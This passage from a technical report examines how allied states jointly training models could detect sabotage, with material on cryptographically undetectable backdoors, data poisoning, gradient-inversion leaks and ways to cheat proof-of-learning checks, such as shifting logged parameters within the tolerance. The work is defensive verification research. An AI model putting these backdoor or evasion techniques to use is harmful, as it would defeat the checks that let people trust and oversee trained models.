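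The strength of the result depends on how much the tester can see. If the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, the trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model. The proof assumes only that some calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, as most modern cryptography does. The trainer ties the trigger to a digital signature, so the model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature, which only the key holder can produce. A tester who stumbled on a trigger would have forged a signature, so running a million more test pictures would hardly help. This kind of backdoor usually survives further training, so B could not count on fine-tuning to remove it.

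A tester who can read the parameters is harder to fool, because they might notice that the network checks signatures, even though they could not find an input that triggers the signature backdoor. So for such testers, Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability only for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer, and under more specific assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. In these constructions, the trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that C had run the right program would therefore not rule out such a backdoor unless the partners also controlled the source of its random numbers.

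A, B and C all receive the parameters, so the narrower result is the relevant one for them, and researchers have been widening it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends it to standard image classifiers, again under a hardness assumption, and reports that three existing detectors did little better than chance. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that in one class of deep networks the tampering stays almost perfectly hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power. These networks have a random first layer that training never changes, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The backdoor also has a different effect, which is to let the key holder produce very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the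 same.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider without the key can fool the model more effectively than the key holder can. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable without giving its owner an advantage. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, one of whom works at a US government cybersecurity laboratory, built a small version and found no detectable difference from a clean model (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). They warn that the hardness proofs apply as the problem grows and may give no guarantee at the sizes they tried.

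The theorem fits some parts of the alliance's work better than others. The key holder must control the input precisely, which is easy when filling in a form but hard when painting a truck that a drone will photograph through haze, so a language model that reads documents is probably more exposed than A's drone. The theorem also concerns a trainer who delivers a finished model. C delivers an update, which the aggregator averages with two others, so the theorem describes C's position less well than that of the aggregator or the company that supplied the base model.

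A partner that can influence only the data is in an even weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that an attacker plants purely through the labels of training examples. If a model can learn the secret trigger rule from those examples during training, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it in the same way. Kaneko tested this on four language models and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not learn.

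The defender must be able to read the parameters and have enough examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and those examples might become available only after several incidents. Kaneko also excludes training inputs that the attacker has crafted around a secret. Within those limits, the data-sharing mode gives A and B some protection from C that federated learning does not, because C no longer controls any part of the training. But the state that trains on the pooled data has all the powers that the 2022 theorem assumes, so if A does the training, B and C are at risk.

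### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the four cryptographers later looked for a way round their own theorem. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe removing backdoors without first detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gets 15 percent of sums wrong. Instead of asking it for x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, and then asks the program to add the two answers. The u cancels out. The program never receives the original question, so a wrong answer planted at x + y does no damage. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right with a probability of

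```
0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61
```

This is more than half, so the user can repeat the procedure with new values of u and take the most common result, which will almost always be correct.

The trick works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. Their proofs also require the inputs to follow a known distribution. Nobody has shown that recognising an ambulance is a task of this kind, and there is no obvious way to split a photograph into two random photographs and add the answers.

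They also assume that the attacker controls the model but not the true answers. In a joint project, though, C may have supplied some of the labels that the others treat as true. The cleaned model is also accurate only on average, so it may still misclassify ambulances even though an attacker can no longer choose which inputs it gets wrong.

A simpler defence, from the 2022 paper, is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers, which cancels the effect of small triggers. The defender must know roughly how large the trigger is, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plant a trigger that still works despite it.

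### Honest partners who look like saboteurs

Suppose C's images come from the Arctic, and those from A and B come from a desert. In snow, a vehicle is often the darkest thing in view, so training on C's images strengthens the parameters that link dark patches to vehicles. In the desert, many dark patches are shadows and rocks, while the trucks are the colour of sand, so training on A's and B's images weakens those parameters. C's update therefore changes these parameters in the opposite direction from the other two, even though all three states have labelled everything correctly.

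As in the earlier snow example, the aggregator can't tell from the updates alone whether C is sabotaging the model. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a theorem about this problem by comparing two cases that look identical to the aggregator.

Suppose that a value of 0 for a single parameter best suits the images of A and B, a value of 1 best suits C's, and each state counts equally. If C is honest, the best joint value is the average, 1/3. If C is corrupt and only pretends to have such images, its preference should not count, and the best value is 0. The aggregator receives the same updates in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The safest choice is 1/6, halfway between the two, which is wrong by 1/6 (about 0.17) in either case.

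The general result is that, in at least one of the two cases,

```
squared error  ≥  δ × ζ² / 4
```

where δ (delta) is the share of partners that may be corrupt. ζ² (zeta squared) is an upper limit on the variance between honest partners, meaning the average squared distance of their updates from their mean. If C is honest, the variance in the example is 2/9, and the proof sets the limit a little higher, at 1/3. With one corrupt partner in three, the formula gives 1/3 × 1/3 / 4 = 1/36, which is the square of 1/6. (Strictly, it measures how steep the error curve still is when training ends. In this example, that equals the distance from the best value.)

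If one partner in ten were corrupt and ζ² stayed the same, the minimum would be 0.1 × 1/3 / 4, or about 0.0083, and the error about 0.09. If the partners' data were all alike, ζ² and the minimum would both be zero. Neither longer training nor a better rule for combining the updates reduces the minimum. But the minimum describes the worst case, so a particular alliance may do better.

Karimireddy and colleagues found one way to do better. A large network may have enough parameters to fit every partner's data at once, recognising dark trucks on snow and pale ones on sand, and they think most realistic models do. Honest updates then shrink towards zero during training, so a partner still sending large updates near the end stands out. But the conditions for their guarantee get harder to meet as the share of corrupt partners grows, and one in three is a large share.

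It also fails if the partners disagree about the labels, as A and B did over oil tankers. No set of parameters can fit both sets of labels, so the partners' updates never shrink to zero, and a saboteur can pass off malicious updates as part of the disagreement. Neutral labels therefore help with security as well as with the law.

The other solution is to use information from outside the updates. A could take a few hundred pictures of vehicles in snow and use them to test whether C's update helps. For three states, this is probably the most practical approach.

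A saboteur can also send updates that an inspector would find nothing wrong with. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an attack in which a corrupt participant copies an honest one. If B could see A's updates and always sent the same numbers, the median of the three would always be A's value, and the model would learn nothing from C's Arctic images.

### What an update reveals

The partners could settle many of these doubts by looking at each other's images, but the point of federated learning is to avoid that. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that an update can sometimes give the images away. A snooper who has the model and an update starts with random noise as a guess at the picture, calculates the update that this guess would have produced, and compares it with the real one. The snooper then keeps adjusting the guess to make this difference smaller:

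```
‖ update from the guessed picture and label  −  real update ‖²
```

By the time the two updates matched, the guess was almost identical to the original picture. The method also recovered three sentences from a conference website, with only a few wrong words.

The test conditions helped the attacker. The networks had not yet been trained, Zhu and colleagues had altered the image network to suit the method, and each update came from one picture or a small group. Adding enough noise to the updates to protect the data made the model much less accurate. On one set of photographs, accuracy was 76.3 percent without noise. A moderate amount of noise cut it to 73.3 percent and did not stop the leak, while ten times as much stopped the leak but cut accuracy to 45.3 percent. Leaving out the smallest values in each update worked better.

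*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that later attacks can handle large groups of pictures, combine what several training rounds reveal, and recover text from language models. It is less clear how often they would work outside a laboratory. According to *SPEAR++* (2025), it is poorly understood when they pose a realistic threat.

The evidence closest to A's drone is fairly reassuring. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested three object detectors, the type of model that finds vehicles in a picture. None leaked recognisable images during normal training, but one did when participants trained it with a setting meant for running an already trained model. For modern image models, the team considers reconstruction improbable, even from an update based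 on a single picture. Most of the team work for Scaleout, a Swedish federated learning company, so independent replication would be useful.

Valadi and colleagues assume that the server follows the agreed procedure and has no model of what the images probably look like. Allied intelligence services can't safely make either assumption. If A runs the server, it could build such a model from its own 60,000 vehicle images. An earlier attack that used this kind of knowledge recovered detailed pictures from a type of network that many image models now use.

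A snooper may be able to learn something secret from an update without recovering the picture. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a program to detect from an update whether the data behind it had a certain property. An ally might use this method to find out that C has photographs of a particular radar, and that fact could be the most secret thing about the photographs.

Doubts like these have already helped end a civilian project. Two Swedish healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart patients would return to hospital. Valadi and colleagues report that the national privacy authority concluded that an attacker might be able to extract patients' information from the model's parameters, and that the providers did not extend the project.

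### Masks that cancel

The usual remedy for leaks is secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. *DisAgg* (2026) credits Bonawitz and colleagues (2017) with the first practical method. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for every parameter. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

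This example uses the ambulance parameter from federated averaging. Each state first multiplies its update by its weight, which gives +0.12 for A, +0.03 for B and −0.10 for C. The pairwise masks are 4.0 for A and B, −7.0 for A and C, and 2.5 for B and C.

| State | Weighted update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
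| A | +0.12 | +4.0 | −7.0 | | −2.88 |
| B | +0.03 | −4.0 | | +2.5 | −1.47 |
| C | −0.10 | | +7.0 | −2.5 | +4.40 |
| Total | +0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |

The total is still +0.05. Real systems use very large whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so nobody can learn anything from a masked number on its own.

It also tells an inspector nothing. C's +4.40 consists almost entirely of masks and would look just as random if C's labels had been correct. The median, clipping and Krum all need to see individual updates, so the server cannot apply them in the usual way. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that a participant can then submit any faulty parameters it likes, and that the server may have no data of its own with which to test the result. After the strike, an investigator who opened the server's archive would find only −2.88, −1.47 and +4.40. (C could still prove some facts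 about its update without unmasking it, which comes up later.)

With three participants, the masks do not protect much. *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) defines the method for three or more, because with two, each could subtract its own number from the total to get the other's. If A runs the server, it can subtract its +0.12 from the total and learn that B and C together sent −0.07, though not which of them caused it. If A and B work together, they can calculate C's update exactly.

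Dropouts make this worse. *LightSecAgg* (2021) works through a three-user example in which the server can still recover the total if one user drops out. But if C lost its connection, the total would cover only A and B, and A could work out B's whole update.

Secure aggregation was a sensible choice for millions of phones, where one person's update matters little and nobody plans to inspect it. It seems poorly suited to three states, because no state can see the others' updates on its own, yet any two can work together to reveal the third's. They could use this weakness by agreeing beforehand that two partners may jointly unmask the third's update for an official inquiry.

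### What a test can still measure

The partners can still measure how often the model goes wrong in conditions they expect to meet. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a user can estimate a model's average error from random samples without trusting whoever trained it. The number needed grows with one over the square of the margin of error. If the partners want to be 95 percent confident that the measured rate is within a margin m of the true one, a standard formula called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of pictures:

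```
n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × m²)
```

For a margin of five percentage points, m is 0.05 and n is 738. If the model labelled 221 of 738 pictures of ambulances as trucks, or 30 percent, the partners could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was between 25 and 35 percent. Halving the margin would take four times as many pictures.

Those 738 pictures cover one set of conditions. To measure the rate separately in snow, sand and woodland, by day and by night, the partners would need 4,428. That is more than four times the number of ambulances in their training set. They would also have to take new pictures, because a model can do well on old ones simply by having trained on them.

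The calculation holds even if C is dishonest and the model contains an undetectable backdoor. It requires only that the partners label the test pictures correctly, draw them at random from the conditions in question, and do not change the model afterwards. But a vehicle that somebody has prepared to set off a backdoor is not a random draw, so a low error rate does not show how the model will classify it. Against such vehicles, A needs a check that does not depend on the shared model, such as a second sensor or a person watching the video.

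## Proving how a contribution was trained

A test shows how C's update behaves on the test images. B could also ask C to prove that it made the update by starting from the current joint model, running the training program the partners had agreed on, and using a fixed set of images. C's computer can sign a report of what it ran, an inspector can repeat some of the training, or C can supply a mathematical proof. These methods differ greatly in how much work they take and in whom B has to trust.

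They work best if C first commits to its images. C applies a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, to each labelled image. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. C sends the last fingerprint to A and B before training starts. A and B can't work out the pictures from it, but C can no longer change a picture or a label without producing a different fingerprint. C can also prove later that a particular image was in the set by supplying the neighbouring fingerprints on its path up the tree, of which there are 14 for a set of 10,000 images.

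### A signed report from C's computer

Remote attestation lets one computer show another what software it is running. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the attester as the computer that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. For example, a bank's system might refuse to deal with a computer that is not in a known good state. In the alliance, the attester would be C's training server, and the relying party would be the aggregator, which has to decide whether to include C's update.

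The partners have to choose a verifier. If A runs both the aggregator and the verifier, B has to take A's word for C's honesty, so B should do its own checking. If C objects that the evidence describes its computers in detail, it could show the evidence to one office that all three states trust, and everyone else would get only the result.

The evidence comes from a measured start-up, in which each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory fingerprints the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then fingerprints the core of the operating system, which could fingerprint the training program. Because each layer's fingerprint is recorded before the layer runs, a tampered layer can't prevent its own fingerprint from being recorded. The computer signs the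 list of fingerprints with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified, and the verifier compares the list with the fingerprints of approved software.

A measured start-up shows which software started, but someone could still interfere with that software afterwards. Modern chips therefore offer a protected enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system does not have, and it detects tampering. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version in which Intel's technology protects the main processor and Nvidia's extends the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the training.

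### How B would check C's update

With an enclave, a check could go like this:

1. A, B and C agree on a training program. Each builds it from the source code and confirms that the others get the same fingerprint.
2. C sends the others the fingerprint of its labelled images.
3. B sends C a new random number, so that C cannot reuse an old report.
4. C's server measures its software as it starts, and loads the program into the enclave.
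5. The program fingerprints the starting model and C's images, and stops if either fingerprint is wrong. Otherwise it trains the model and produces an update.
6. The chip signs a report with the fingerprints of the software, the images, the starting model and the update, along with B's random number.
7. B traces the signature back to the chip makers' certificates and compares every fingerprint. If they all match, B tells the aggregator to accept the update.

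The chip measures only the software, so the software has to check the data. The partners should therefore read its code carefully for loopholes, such as an option to load more images from another folder.

A valid report would rule out model poisoning, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues found far more effective than data poisoning. The program could also count C's images, so C could not claim to have 60,000 when it had 10,000, though C could still copy each image six times unless the program removed duplicates. To block backdoors that a trainer plants by tampering only with the random numbers, the program could take those numbers from a seed to which all three states contribute after C has committed to its images.

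B and C can use the same method to check A. If A's aggregator runs in an enclave, they can confirm that it combines the updates as agreed. The enclave could also clip the updates or take their median without anyone in A seeing them. Secure aggregation makes both operations difficult because it masks the individual updates.

### The cost of an enclave

On current hardware, enclaves slow training only moderately. Asad and Grunseid trained models with and without this protection on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. A training step for a 41-billion-parameter language model took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, a slowdown of 13 percent. Another model of about the same size, which uses only part of its network at a time, slowed by 11 percent. Encrypting the traffic between the GPUs caused the whole delay, so a drone model that fits on a single GPU should slow down less. The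 delay rose to 24 percent when the 41-billion-parameter model used a less precise number format.

Older results were far worse. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that training on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as training without the protection, and 3.03 times as long after tuning. The two experiments used different set-ups, so better chips may explain only part of the improvement.

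Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. They measured only speed, not whether the protection holds, and left out the time needed for start-up and attestation. They also used a single server. Training across several servers would be harder, because protected mode blocks the fastest way of moving data between GPUs in different machines.

### When the suspect owns the machine

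In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke protections of this kind. That may not worry a company that rents computers in a guarded data centre, but C owns its server, keeps it in its own building and can spend months on it. If C extracted the signing key, it could sign a report about a program it had never run, and B would not detect the forgery. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, and that a computer on one's own premises may therefore deserve trust that other people's computers do not.

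So attestation protects the alliance best when C is honest and an outsider has broken into its network, because an intruder working from abroad can't attach equipment to C's memory chips. To get the same protection against C itself, the partners could put the training servers in a building that all three states guard, but C would then have to bring its secret images there.

B's check also ends with a certificate from a chip maker. The firms that hold these root keys are based in one or two allied states, and Intel and Nvidia are both American. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) calls this dependence on a few companies a liability for international verification. If A is the chip makers' home state, it might persuade one of them to certify a key for a rigged chip, so B and C would be relying on A even while checking it. Given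 the Crypto AG case, an ally could reasonably raise this concern.

### Repeating part of the training

An inspector who does not trust C's chips can repeat some of C's training on another computer. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a log for this purpose. The log contains the model's parameters at intervals during training, the data used to get from each saved version to the next, signatures of that data, and the settings. The inspector picks some steps, starts from the logged parameters, repeats the calculation and compares the results. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a formal version of the test:

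```
distance( w_next ,  g(w, x) )  ≤  ε
```

Here `w` is the logged parameters before a step, `x` the images used in it, `g` the agreed training calculation, and `w_next` the logged parameters afterwards. The tolerance ε (epsilon) is there because two identical runs seldom give exactly the same numbers. Computers round every result, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits,

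```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1010
```

A GPU adds up many numbers in whatever order its parts finish, and a different model of GPU may divide the work differently.

C could exploit the tolerance. Suppose its training takes 200 steps, the tolerance for the ambulance parameter is 0.006 per step, and honest training would raise that parameter by 0.15 in total. At each step, C shifts the logged value down by a further 0.00575. Every step passes because the inspector starts each check from the previous logged value. But the shifts add up to 200 × 0.00575 = 1.15, so C ends with an update of 0.15 − 1.15 = −1.0. This example is simplified, but *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reports that a dishonest trainer can defeat the scheme in practice.

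The partners could remove the tolerance by making the GPUs add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this adds 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the training time of a language model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. The inspector can then insist on exactly the same numbers, but probably needs the same type of GPU and the same software as C. A fixed order also wastes 64 to 89 percent of the bandwidth between GPUs with some ways of splitting a large model between them. C's drone model is probably small enough to avoid that problem.

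A less demanding approach, from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), checks only whether the declared data went into the training. A language model briefly performs unusually well on examples it has just seen, so an inspector with saved versions of the model can check whether this effect follows the declared order of the data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that extra data need not disturb the pattern, and in its tests the method was poor at detecting additions. C could train on all 10,000 declared images and then on a few hundred undeclared ones, and might not be caught.

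Liu and Sharma's software records a compressed fingerprint of the parameters and data at every training step in a signed chain. While training continues, it repeats about 1 percent of the steps, chosen at random, as a check. This added at most 19 percent to the training time of a language model with 2 billion parameters. The software almost always detected substituted data in the amounts that earlier studies had found were enough to poison a model.

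Those amounts affect many steps. If C tampers with k steps, a 1 percent check catches at least one of them with a probability of

```
1 − 0.99^k
```

This gives 95 percent for 299 steps but only 6 percent for six steps. C has 10,000 images, and its training may take only a few hundred steps, so the partners should repeat every step.

The signed log also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer and produces the signatures. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or alter this program. That assumption seems reasonable when the trainer is a university, but intelligence agencies employ specialists in reverse-engineering such programs.

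Repeating a training step also requires the images used in it, and the partners chose federated learning to avoid sharing them. An inspector from B would have to work inside C's building, or an enclave would have to repeat the step.

### Proof without seeing the images

A zero-knowledge proof can convince B that a statement is true without telling B anything else. For training, C would prove that it produced its update by running the agreed program on the committed images. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the training method is not secret, because the verifier needs to know what to check. That suits partners who have already agreed on a program.

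Training consists mostly of multiplying and adding, so many of these proofs rely on a quick way to check enormous sums, called the sumcheck protocol. Suppose C claims that

```
f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy
```

adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. B could simply add the four values, which are 0, 2, 3 and 6, but wants a method that also works for a billion cases.

- C adds up the cases for y and sends what remains, g(x) = 5x + 3. B checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
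- B picks a random number for x, say 7, and calculates g(7) = 38.
- C puts x = 7 into f and sends h(y) = 10y + 14. B checks that h(0) + h(1) = 14 + 24 = 38.
- B picks a random number for y, say 4, and calculates h(4) = 54. B then works out f(7, 4) directly, and it is also 54.

If the true total were not 11, C would have to send a false formula for g to pass B's check. A false straight line crosses the true one at no more than one point, so the two would almost certainly differ at B's random x. C would then have to support another false number, which B would discover by working out f directly. Each extra variable doubles the number of cases but adds only one round, so a sum over a billion cases takes about 30 rounds. In a real proof, C also keeps f hidden behind commitments, and B learns only that the checks succeeded.

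Checking a proof of training takes far less time than producing one. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built a system for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Each training step on 16 images took 22 minutes to prove. Checking the proof took 103 milliseconds, regardless of the number of training steps.

One pass through C's 10,000 images would take 625 such steps. At 22 minutes each, the proof would take nine and a half days, whereas the AUKUS partners say they can adapt a model in under ten hours. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a later figure of about 15 minutes per step for the same system, or six and a half days in total. Other designs are much faster. *zkDL* (2023) describes one that needs less than a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters, so 625 steps might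 take about ten minutes. These times depend on the type of network, the hardware and the exact statement being proved, so C would have to measure them on its own model.

Researchers have since developed such proofs for language models, mainly for fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one training step on one example took two to four minutes, and preparing the commitments took another three to nine. Verification took less than four seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) estimates that the proof takes about a thousand times as long as the training step. It also lists a newer system that proves a step in 17 to 31 seconds on two to four GPUs, but it doesn't give the size of the model.

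The overhead might be acceptable for fine-tuning on a few hundred intelligence reports. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), an accepted proof rules out data from outside the approved set, skipped or reordered steps, and changed settings. It can also show, without revealing which examples were used, that the trainer kept to a quota. C might use this to prove that a certain proportion of its reports came from sources it was free to share.

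The proofs also cover a slightly different calculation from the one C's GPU performs, because they use exact whole-number arithmetic and C must first convert the model to rounded values. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory how to avoid this. In its protocol, the verifier always accepts an honest result within a small distance of the exact answer, and almost always rejects one beyond a larger distance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the GPU's actual rounding, and expect a working demonstration for large models in about three years.

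### Proving the result

C can save a great deal of computing by proving only how well its model performs. In the method of Liang and colleagues, the trainer first commits to the finished model. The auditor then chooses test examples, and the trainer proves what the committed model scores on them. The computing required does not depend on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. Those times cover the main calculations, not the complete proof.

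A and B usually don't need the cryptography, because in ordinary federated averaging they can get C's update and run the test themselves. They should still copy the order of events, with C sending a fingerprint of its update before it sees the test pictures, so that it cannot train that update on them. The proof is useful when C masks its update or wants to keep its model private.

The score is not evidence of which images C used. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) keeps the link to a committed dataset without proving every training step. Instead, the trainer shows that the model is close to the best one for that dataset. This makes most sense for simple models with a single best solution, which deep networks generally lack.

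### A limit on a masked update

Secure aggregation prevents the aggregator from clipping C's update, but C can still prove that the masked numbers are within a limit. Suppose the update must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. C multiplies it by 1,000, to work in whole numbers, and adds 200. If the update is within the limit, the result, s, lies between 0 and 400.

C then writes both s and 400 − s in binary with nine digits, which can represent 0 to 511. It commits to each digit b and proves that

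```
b × (b − 1) = 0
```

which is true only if b is 0 or 1. If nine binary digits are enough for both numbers, neither can be negative, so s must be between 0 and 400. An update of −1.0 would give s = −800. In the wrap-around arithmetic that these systems use, that becomes an enormous number, and C could not write it in nine digits.

Anyone can combine the commitments to several numbers into a commitment to their total. The aggregator uses this to check that the numbers in the proofs add up to the unmasked total, so C can't give a proof about one number and send a different one.

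In the original example, C could then send nothing below −0.2. This has the same result and drawbacks as clipping. The proof also needs 18 binary digits for every parameter, or about 30 million for the digit-reading network with 1.66 million parameters. Designers can reduce the work by checking a random sample of the parameters.

### Borrowing from plans for rival states

Several recent proposals address the harder problem of how rival powers could check that each side obeys a treaty limiting AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify many such agreements without speculative new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that physical inspection of data centres can often replace technical methods that are not ready. Allies should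 find verification easier than rivals do, since their officers already work in each other's headquarters.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes taps on network cables to record what a data centre does. Inspectors would examine random samples of the records in rooms with no outside connection. The taps would be useful against a state that hides whole training runs, but the alliance mainly needs the room. B could bring a program that C's engineers have read line by line, C could load its own images, and a computer in the room could repeat the sampled steps and report only "pass" or "fail". According to Lawfare, the UK AI Security Institute, the company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have already demonstrated how two sides can inspect such code.

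The partners should write this access into their agreement, because even close allies may refuse it later, as the Dutch found before Hawija. They should also consider how their checks affect one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, warns that combining methods can create new weaknesses. For example, a jointly guarded server building would make it harder for C to tamper with its chips but would also put three countries' secret images in one place.

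### Whether the labels are true

The table compares the methods for C's update. Exact repetition means repeating every step with a fixed order of addition.

| Method | Did C run the agreed program? | Did C use the committed images, and no others? | Are the labels true? | Extra cost | What B must rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation with an enclave | Yes | Yes, if the program checks | No answer | 10 to 13 percent more time on eight GPUs, in most tests | The chip makers, and nobody tampering with the server |
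| Exact repetition | Yes | Yes | No answer | All the training again | An inspector who may see the images |
| Test for declared data | No answer | Misses additions | No answer | Tests on saved versions of the model | An inspector who may see the images |
| Signed log with 1 percent repetition | Probably, if cheating would affect many steps | Probably, on the same condition | No answer | Up to 19 percent more time | C being unable to alter the signing program |
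| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Yes, in rounded arithmetic | Yes | No answer | About 1,000 times the training step, for large language models | Cryptography |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | No answer | No answer | No answer | About two minutes per test text at 13 billion parameters | Cryptography and a good test |
| Size limit on a masked update | No answer | No answer | No answer | Grows with the number of parameters | Cryptography |

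C's 600 mislabelled ambulances would pass every check on its program and data, because C ran the right program on exactly the images it had committed to. A commitment fixes the labels but doesn't verify that they are correct.

Another model could help identify possible labelling errors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a trainer commits to its data and an auditor can later ask for the result of any calculation on it. A could supply its own ambulance detector and ask how many of C's "military trucks" it classifies as ambulances. An enclave could do the same calculation much faster. A count of several hundred would be a good reason to look at the pictures, although it would not show whether A's detector or C's labels were wrong.

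For this particular fault, a person with a small sample would do better than any of the cryptography. Wrong labels make up 6 percent of C's images, so if B picks 50 at random, the chance of getting at least one wrong label is

```
1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 0.95
```

The Merkle tree makes the sample much more convincing, because C has to reveal the 50 images that B picked and can't replace them with better ones. C would show B only one image in 200. But if the ambulances are converted army trucks with mud over their markings, B's inspector may well make the same mistake as C's staff.

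## Records of contributions and tracing a fault to its source

B's inspector looks for wrong labels before training. After the strike, an investigator has to trace the fault back from a drone, a picture of an ambulance and the model's wrong answer, which is much easier if the partners kept good records of every training round.

### Signatures and an append-only log

A hash, the short fingerprint that C uses to commit to its images, shows that a file has not changed, but anyone can calculate one, so it doesn't show whose file it is. C therefore signs the hash. C's computer combines the hash with a private key that only C holds, and A and B check the result with a matching public key. The check fails if someone changes a single label or parameter. The signature also makes it hard for C to deny later that it sent the update, unless somebody stole its key.

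Signed files can still go missing, and a partner could back-date a new one. An append-only log exposes both, because each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it:

```
F(n) = hash( entry n  +  F(n − 1) )
```

If A altered entry 3 in a log of 50, the fingerprints of entries 3 to 50 would all change. B would notice if it had kept its own copy of F(50).

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of its software for signing models in April 2025. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads it, deploys it or builds another model on it. The format is a signed list of hashes of all the model's files (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).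 Governments can sign with their own certificates or use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. According to the software's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, Sigstore records each signing in an append-only log, and a recipient can check that a model appears there. The recipient must also state whose signature to expect (as in the sample commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*), so B needs to know which office in C signs updates.

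A valid signature shows who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, so C's faulty update would pass the signature check. When OpenSSF published the format in June 2025, it still planned to add details such as the sources of the training data. It is working on this with the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, which has its own paper on the subject, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

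### One update, from the images to the drone

The three states could record C's autumn update in six entries:

| Step | What the entry contains | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Data commitment | Fingerprint of C's 10,000 labelled images | C |
| Label guide | Fingerprint of the instructions, code numbers for the labellers, and how many labels a second person checked | C |
| Training run | Fingerprints of the starting model, the program, the settings and the finished update, plus any attestation report | C |
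| Aggregation | Fingerprints of all three updates and the new model, the weights (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) and the combining rule | A, as aggregator |
| Test | Fingerprints of the test pictures and the results | Whoever ran the test |
| Release | The version, the states that received it and the version to return to if it fails | Each state that received it |

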